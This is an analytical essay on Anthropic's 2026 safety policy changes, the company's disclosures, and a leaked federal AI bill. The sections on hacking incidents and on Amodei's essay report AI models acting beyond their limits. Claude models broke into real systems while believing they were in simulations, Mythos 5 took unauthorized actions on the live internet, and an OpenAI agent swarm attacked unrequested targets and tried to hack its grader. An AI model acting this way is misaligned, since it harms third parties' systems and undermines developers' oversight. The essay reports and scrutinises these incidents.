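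In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider pausing" even where neither commitment applies, which leaves the decision to its own judgment. The company has also rewritten its definition of "highly capable" twice. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Merely keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed doesn't count. In November 2026, four months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold.

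In return for these looser promises, Anthropic now has to disclose much more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. The company promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By April Anthropic had met two goals, launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then sensibly replaced the first with more detailed goals, since launching a project is far easier than succeeding at it.

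Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, including at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must explain why its models' benefits justify the dangers. If it goes ahead largely because competitors would create the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it did to get governments to act, and have both the board and the trust approve the report.

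Outside review could be the most valuable addition. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic, see almost everything, and can publish criticism. But Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge the report's conclusions. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains that suitable reviewers barely exist yet, and that the company could not easily answer an unfair review in public without revealing secrets.

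Two later changes had opposite effects on oversight. In April the trust gained the power to request reviews and approve the reviewer. In July Anthropic narrowed its promise of fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive. Staff who received the unredacted reports were supposed to notice if the public version hid too much, and fewer people can now do so.

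### The case for the change

Anthropic presented the old policy as a partial success. Level 3 had proved affordable, and to reach it the company had built better filters against requests for help with weapons. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

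The higher safety levels would be harder to meet. The research organization RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers, but says it is "currently not possible" to achieve and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined Levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

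Anthropic's central argument for version 3 was that if one company stopped and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky has made this case in more detail. He worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a pause would look like a false alarm while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. Finally, he argues that a company near the front has more credibility when it proposes that everyone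 slow down, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as an excuse for falling behind.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the promise put pressure on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect such models from state hackers in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Finding that a model had crossed one of the thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

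Public evidence from the same month supports his view that these judgments had become hard. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, since Level 3 security was already in place, but crossing the next one might have.

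Karnofsky also thinks attainable goals work better than impossible ones. He believes that without the RSP, Anthropic would never have made its models so resistant to attempts to extract weapons advice, because the work needed help from busy people across the company. The Level 4 security requirement led to no such effort. People could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

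Karnofsky is not a neutral judge. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and critics have pointed out how much both stand to gain financially from the company's success. But he has been more candid than most corporate officials would be. He accepted significant responsibility for the change and agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

### The objections, and the replies to them

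Many critics think the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. They object that the company should never have made the promise, or should face consequences for breaking it. They read the 2023 text as an unconditional commitment, understandably, because Anthropic printed the promise to pause in bold and included a footnote about other companies' models.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers weren't following similar rules. Version 2.2 contains such a warning in its clause about rivals without equivalent safeguards. Under that clause, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, but it would also acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

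That reply addresses only part of the objection. The old exception applied after a competitor had created a specific danger. In version 3, Anthropic gave up the general promise in advance, while stating that the situation it feared had not arisen. The company could have waited until it needed the exception. Karnofsky considered waiting, but he feared that staff would be working from two incompatible plans in the meantime, and that a last-minute change would teach other companies to drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

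A second complaint is that people relied on the promise. One longtime critic reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses had his crew bind him to the mast. A senior Anthropic researcher had publicly rebuked a skeptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. The researcher replies that they were clear, but that this never guaranteed they wouldn't change. Others argue that people chose careers partly because of the commitment. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of who made important plans as a result.

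The critics have the stronger argument, because this commitment was in a published policy. Some of them had earlier been reassured by an understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, but no one could point to a statement in which Anthropic had promised that. It is much harder to establish how many people changed their careers because of the published commitment, but Anthropic plainly gained trust from it, and its own employees described it as firm.

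The most damaging charge is that a promise is worth little if a company drops it just before it would constrain the company. Karnofsky's own account partly supports this, since he expected the requirements to become painful fairly soon. He replies that he doesn't believe any frontier company would stop for long because of such a policy, and that it is better to admit this early than to discover it at the last moment. He also argues that Anthropic could not revise the RSP at will, since changing it took a year of effort. That effort does show internal resistance, but outsiders could not see it, and they still have to decide how much to trust the promises in version 3, which the company can revise by the same process. One commentator was more reassured by stands Anthropic had already taken, as in its dispute with the Department of War, than by promises about what it would do later.

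Underneath much of this lies a disagreement about whether companies could coordinate at all. Critics worry that by accepting the logic of the race, Anthropic made rivals less willing to hold back and encouraged those who never wanted to. Karnofsky thinks today's race isn't a coordination problem of that kind, because at least some competitors would press ahead whatever Anthropic did. If he is right, the old promise bought little restraint from anyone else. Yet persuading rivals by example was one of the policy's original purposes, so his argument also limits what the race to the top can achieve when safety becomes expensive. (Amodei defended the changes himself in his reply to Calvin, eight months after the rewrite.)

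Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported on 11 February, about two weeks before the rewrite, that Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic, partly over advances in AI. Sharma complained that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most" and, by Semafor's account, cited concerns about bioterrorism and other risks. This is a serious complaint from someone who worked on safety there, but the quoted words don't mention the RSP or a particular broken promise. Semafor's report doesn't connect the resignation to the rewrite, though Sharma may have known about it, since Anthropic staff had been discussing it for a year.

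### The frontier compliance framework

Since January 2026 Anthropic has had both a voluntary safety policy, the RSP, and a Frontier Compliance Framework written to satisfy California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic published the framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law. Anthropic also uses the framework to help meet New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

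The framework covers hacking, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes how Anthropic sorts models into capability tiers, limits the dangers, protects models from theft and responds to safety incidents. The RSP still states what the company considers best practice, including where that goes beyond the law. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. Version 3 of the RSP uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and leaves the legal definitions to the compliance documents.

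When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its own best-known commitment because of competition, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

Calvin describes the framework as a weaker supplement to the RSP, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The framework is indeed less ambitious, since Anthropic reserves its higher aims for the RSP, but it has more legal force because California can fine a developer for breaking it.

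Calvin's point about internal use is harder to settle. Anthropic's summary of the framework mentions no limits on internal use, which is consistent with his claim, but a summary can leave out provisions. The framework does address sabotage and loss of control, which can happen inside a company before it releases anything. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law also requires developers to confidentially give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This reporting requirement doesn't stop a company from using a model.

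The RSP has moved in the same direction. Under version 2.2, the safeguards on a deployed model applied to Anthropic's employees as well as its customers. Version 3 includes strict controls on employees' use mainly as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own firm commitment is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model adds significant risk. By then, its staff may have been using the model for a month or more.

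## Summer 2026: rapid expansion, hacking incidents and a call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to stop unilaterally, and it was buying what it needed to go much faster. Four of Calvin's nine criticisms concern that growth. Two others concern the company's letter to Congress about Claude breaking into outside computer systems and its remark about doing safety "from second place". In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, which made the growth harder to explain.

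### Chips and computing contracts

On 5 August Anthropic disclosed that it planned to develop its own AI chip, after rumors dating back to April. According to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), the company will design the chip together with its future language models. This cuts waste, because an off-the-shelf chip may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs. Anthropic was looking for chip designers and verification engineers, who check that a design will work as expected. One job posting described simulations in which Claude would learn to do some of this checking.

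SiliconANGLE expected the chip to specialize in inference (running a finished model), which is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense. OpenAI had unveiled its own inference chip in June, designed with Broadcom in only nine months with help from AI. So the chip team looks like normal business for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic was following a rival rather than setting an example. But cheaper inference also lowers the cost of running Claude as a researcher, and automated research is the part of the expansion that worries safety advocates most.

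Calvin put Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion. A week after he wrote, the company filed to sell shares. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the filing listed $800 billion in contracts for two kinds of AI chip, Google's TPUs and graphics processors (GPUs). The two totals may not cover the same deals, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic signed another $300 billion of contracts in a week.

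Either figure far exceeds Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, which was $8.9 billion. At that rate, the company would take about 45 years to spend $800 billion, so the contracts only make sense if it expects to grow many times over.

Downing also reported that most of that $8.9 billion went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. This partly supports Calvin's fourth point, about massive internal spending on computing power to accelerate AI research. Calvin's complaint is about using AI to speed up AI research, but research and development would normally also include training the next Claude and running safety experiments.

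### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

Calvin's third point is that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The list, as Mowshowitz gives it, puts the verb in quotation marks and doesn't define it. It could mean that Claude plans and carries out a task while a person checks the result, or only that Claude does more of the work than the person. The tasks Claude leads might also be shorter than the rest, in which case they would account for less than 26% of working hours.

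Even on a generous reading, 26% implies less acceleration than one might think. Suppose that all tasks take equally long, that people do them one after another, and that Claude finishes its share *p* of them *f* times as fast as a person would. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, then gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*f*)

If Claude leads 26% of the tasks (*p* = 0.26) and does them five times as fast, research goes about 1.26 times as fast. Even if Claude took no time, the remaining 74% of the work would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. To double the pace, Claude would have to lead at least half of the tasks.

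But Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead. If it finished its own 26% instantly and cut the time for everything else by about a third, the work would go twice as fast overall, which is roughly the acceleration METR estimated for Anthropic in November. The formula also leaves out two opposing effects. Cheap AI labor lets a company try experiments it would otherwise have skipped, while a shortage of computing power can delay experiments however quickly Claude writes the code for them. The 26% figure is therefore good evidence that Claude had become an important part of Anthropic's research staff, but it doesn't reliably show how fast the research was going. The distinction matters because the current RSP defines a "highly capable" model partly by a doubling in the rate of progress, not by a share of tasks.

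### Claude in other people's systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs and affected three organizations.

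A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, explains how the company found it and then searched for more.

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July disclosure | About 141,000 | AI agents searched hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access | Three incidents |
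| August | A set the first search had missed | Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR | A fourth incident, from January 2026 |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million | An initial scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged | The same four, and nothing else as serious |

All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. As is standard in tests of what a model can do, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

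Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude might have had internet access, but in many of them it may have had none. A more useful measure would be how often Claude attacked a real system in the runs where it could have, and that rate could be much higher.

The fourth incident is the most troubling for Anthropic's oversight of its own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into a stranger's system when Anthropic judged in February that the model was below its threshold for automated research. Anthropic found out about six months after that judgment, because it was preparing to show its records to an outside organization. The later search was far more thorough, though it still relied largely on Claude to review the behavior of Claude models.

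On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident. Claude Mythos 5, which belongs to Anthropic's class of models with strong hacking ability, had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. As in the other tests, the model was running without its usual safeguards. This time, however, the testers had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

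### The letter to Congress

Anthropic also wrote to Congress about Claude's hacking, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." Calvin quoted this line in his seventh criticism and added that the company later walked the letter back.

The sentence understandably annoyed people who work on AI safety. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what it did there. A model can be badly supervised and also do something wrong. The British incident weakens the explanation further, because Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions without any misconfiguration.

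Anthropic could defend the sentence by reading "misaligned goals" narrowly, to mean secret goals of the model's own. Claude had been told it was in a simulation and was attempting the kind of task its testers had set, which doesn't require a secret goal. But a model can be dangerous without one. If it damages other people's property because it is too intent on finishing an exercise, it is still acting against its developers' intentions, and a more capable model with the same habit would do more damage.

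By 31 August Anthropic was publicly saying something close to this. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models. One was motivated reasoning, which here presumably means accepting weak reasons to believe that a real target was simulated. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. The letter is harder to excuse because the company already knew of tendencies in Claude that could help explain the break-ins.

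The mistake also matters for Amodei's strategy, whose final step is for lawmakers to turn good practice into law. A model that attacks strangers' systems to complete an exercise is a much stronger reason to legislate than a misconfigured test, which a company and its contractor can fix themselves. Congress needed to hear about the attacks from Anthropic, which likes to be the first to disclose bad news.

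The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the law covers a model once customers can use it, but not during testing, when these incidents happened.

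### The White House accord and "second place"

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the big technology companies and published a safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed it, but its commitments are voluntary. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

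The one-page accord asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but stressed to reporters that it was only "a start".

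Calvin's eighth criticism is that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after the accord. He doesn't name the speaker or give an exact date, so the remark could have come at any time between 29 September and his post on 19 October. Basu quotes nothing like it in his account of the day of the accord. Amodei later took responsibility for the comment on the company's behalf, but he may not have made it himself.

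The remark, whoever made it, goes much further than Amodei's argument that safety practices spread better from the frontier. Taken literally, it would mean that safety work is wasted at every company except the leader, which is nearly the opposite of what a race to the top requires.

Only one company can be first, so if all six signatories believed the remark, each would have a safety reason to overtake the others. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that pressure makes teams cut their precautions. A more charitable reading of the remark is that a company has to work with the most capable models to study their dangers. That is a reasonable argument for being near the front, which includes second place.

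### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The remark sounded worse because of an essay Amodei had published on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei specified that this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

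The first of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He said this process, called recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

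The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

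His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.
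2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of the most useful agreements would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

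Anthropic immediately adopted the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. This went well beyond the RSP, which requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only in certain circumstances. The discovery of the January break-in suggests why the step might help, since the prospect of showing METR the transcripts led to the discovery of a gap in Anthropic's own search. Seventeen days later, the White House accord also called for outside evaluators, though Basu's account of the one-page document mentions nothing as demanding as employee-like access.

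But embedded evaluators don't slow anything down. They make it possible to check whether a company has slowed down, which is useful only once it has agreed to. The limits on progress are all in the second and third steps, where Anthropic could wait for others. This fits the RSP's promise to delay when competitors are careful. The second step would make competitors careful, and evaluators inside each company would supply the evidence. On that reading the essay is an attempt to bring about the conditions under which Anthropic has already promised to wait, and it is a more coherent plan than some critics allowed. (Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November.)

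Amodei also says he did not support calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His argument is sensible about alignment research, but it leaves out other uses of the time. A slower race after 2023 would have given governments longer to write laws, and in the same essay Amodei counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now.

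Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, highlighted Amodei's line "we owe it to humanity to try." Surprisingly, his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both reacted favorably. Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, described a consensus among leading figures that AI development needs to slow down, and wrote that it followed a former researcher's warning about the threats from AI. Researchers including Joe Benton also resigned that week. The timing alone can't show whether the resignations influenced Amodei, and neither of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind concerns them.

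### Why critics saw a contradiction

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, objected early. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercially driven race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. More broadly, Karpf questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

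More evidence for this view emerged within two weeks. Basu reported that, in a leaked draft of its share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI, which has a much worse reputation among safety advocates, said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the contrast with Anthropic makes it look more cautious than it was.

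There are decent answers to the charge of hypocrisy. Amodei later replied that the chip team, the contracts and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. Anthropic disclosed the chip team five weeks before the essay, and a company can hardly build computing capacity at short notice. More computing power can also serve customers or go to safety research, so buying it doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular pace. And a company that proposes a joint slowdown isn't obliged to slow down first, just as a government that proposes an arms treaty doesn't have to disarm before the talks.

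However, if every company slows by the same proportion, the order stays the same and the leading company keeps its customers and influence for longer. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A slowdown that suits Anthropic could still be good for everyone else, but the company gave up little by proposing one, so the proposal is weak evidence of its sincerity.

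The contracts are a more serious problem than the apparent hypocrisy because they could affect what Anthropic can afford to do later. A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs its revenue to grow quickly, and that growth comes from better models. Unless the contracts let Anthropic postpone or cancel a good part of its orders, the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei wanted would leave it paying for chips it had expected to fund through faster progress. Even if he meant everything in the essay in September, he could still find slowing down much more expensive when the payments come due.

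## 16 to 20 October 2026: the leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown five weeks earlier, so readers could now compare that call with the requirements Anthropic wanted Congress to impose.

### How the draft came about

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals Anthropic published in June. One proposal would give governments the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, and Congress was negotiating a deal that would override state AI laws in return for online safety legislation.

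Over the summer the federal government imposed export controls on Anthropic that shut down two of its most advanced models. Officials and executives settled the matter in a rapid series of phone calls, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's article. That experience probably explains why the draft puts so many restraints on the executive branch.

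Within the next few days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's account in a statement on X. He said federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic turned it into legislative language and shared it with a small number of offices already working on the subject. He also said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into a bill.

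Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the statement at length and accepted that a company may ask for less than its ideal law. But he thought that offering this text as late as September was a very bad sign, because it suggested that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he now finds unacceptable. (Amodei later said he had not read the draft.)

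Politico relied on three anonymous sources and did not report which lawmakers had received the text or whether anyone planned to introduce it. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive by 20 October.

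### What the draft contained

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack. Bloomberg led with this test when it picked up the story (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

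The draft relied on independent evaluators to find such risks. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the three kinds would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

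Commerce could not then stop the model on its own authority. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and make a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had written. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

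The draft barred every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Federal rules would replace the overridden laws, requiring frontier companies to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

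### The FRONTIER Act in October

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also covers outside evaluation, emergency blocking and preemption. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It was still in committee in September, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

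| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Weapons covered | Biological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a license from Commerce and must show independence from the industry |
| Who stops a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary, with court review afterward |
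| Commerce's power to set standards | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Must set minimum standards within 180 days and review those for companies' safety frameworks every year |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | No such ban |

The two texts have more in common than the reaction to the leak suggests. Both set the same scale of harm and allow blocking only for an imminent risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office confirms that the FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets.

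So anyone who objects to preemption as such should dislike both. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the FRONTIER Act's parent bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

The main differences are in what happens before a danger becomes an emergency and whether the government must win in court before a model comes off the market.

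### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose evaluators test a new model and conclude that it might help someone with modest training make a biological weapon. They put the chance of an attack within a year at 2% and the likely toll at 10,000 deaths, which gives an expected toll of 200. But they know of nobody planning an attack and can't call the danger imminent. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic was in much the same position after its own biological tests, before it rewrote the RSP.

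Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators have no imminent risk to report, so the 72-hour rule doesn't apply. Commerce could still petition the court, but it would have to prove imminence to a judge who gave its expertise no special weight, and it would very likely lose. No other federal agency or state could suspend the model. The company could release the model once it had published its transparency report. If the weapon were chemical, Commerce would have no case even in an emergency, unless the danger also involved a cyberattack or a loss of control.

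The evaluator has more to do under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), because imminence matters only for emergency orders. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the evaluator to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill also sets out what happens if the precautions fall short.

1. The evaluator sends a report to Commerce and the company at the same time, with recommended corrections.
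2. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them.
3. The evaluator has 7 more days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends Commerce its response and the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Commerce can order another assessment at any time. The evaluator can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, but it can keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company failed to make.

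The company could probably keep selling the model throughout. The fines in this part of the Act apply to companies that fail to hire an evaluator, provide access, respond or publish, but don't clearly apply to a company that responds on time and rejects the advice. Commerce might be able to close this gap, since the Act requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules may be meant for evaluators rather than AI companies, though.

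Whether Commerce could stop the model outright would depend on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale in the table. Read literally, the risk has to be present, but the attack can be a year away. A 2% chance of 10,000 deaths is present from the day the model goes on sale, so Commerce could argue that the model qualifies. A court might reject this reading because it leaves "imminent" with very little meaning.

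But the argument in court would come after Commerce had acted. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

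Existing law gave nobody a clear procedure for stopping this model. Under SB 53, the company would risk a fine for releasing it only if the company had promised in its own safety framework to hold such a model back. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal proposal that the FRONTIER Act grew out of closely tracked all three state laws.

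However, existing law didn't forbid anyone from trying. The administration had just used export controls to shut down two models without first proving to a judge that they posed an imminent danger. A state attorney general could in principle ask a state court for an injunction under general laws against endangering the public. Both methods are uncertain, and a hostile government could easily abuse export controls. But Anthropic's draft would have blocked the state court option, and the federal power it added would have been no use in this case.

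### Blocking a dangerous model

This is why Hashim claimed that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent. Calvin reached a similar conclusion about court orders, and said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He also pointed out that it would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available.

That last objection is weaker than it looks. Commerce could not win without showing an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the judge would already be considering the harm from inaction. Courts also usually weigh both sides before granting an injunction. Still, a company's lawyers would quote the one-sided instruction in every case, and the drafters could easily have made it balanced.

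Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, so it makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that it would be a mistake to set the bar so high that nobody ever used the power. He promised further discussion but no particular change.

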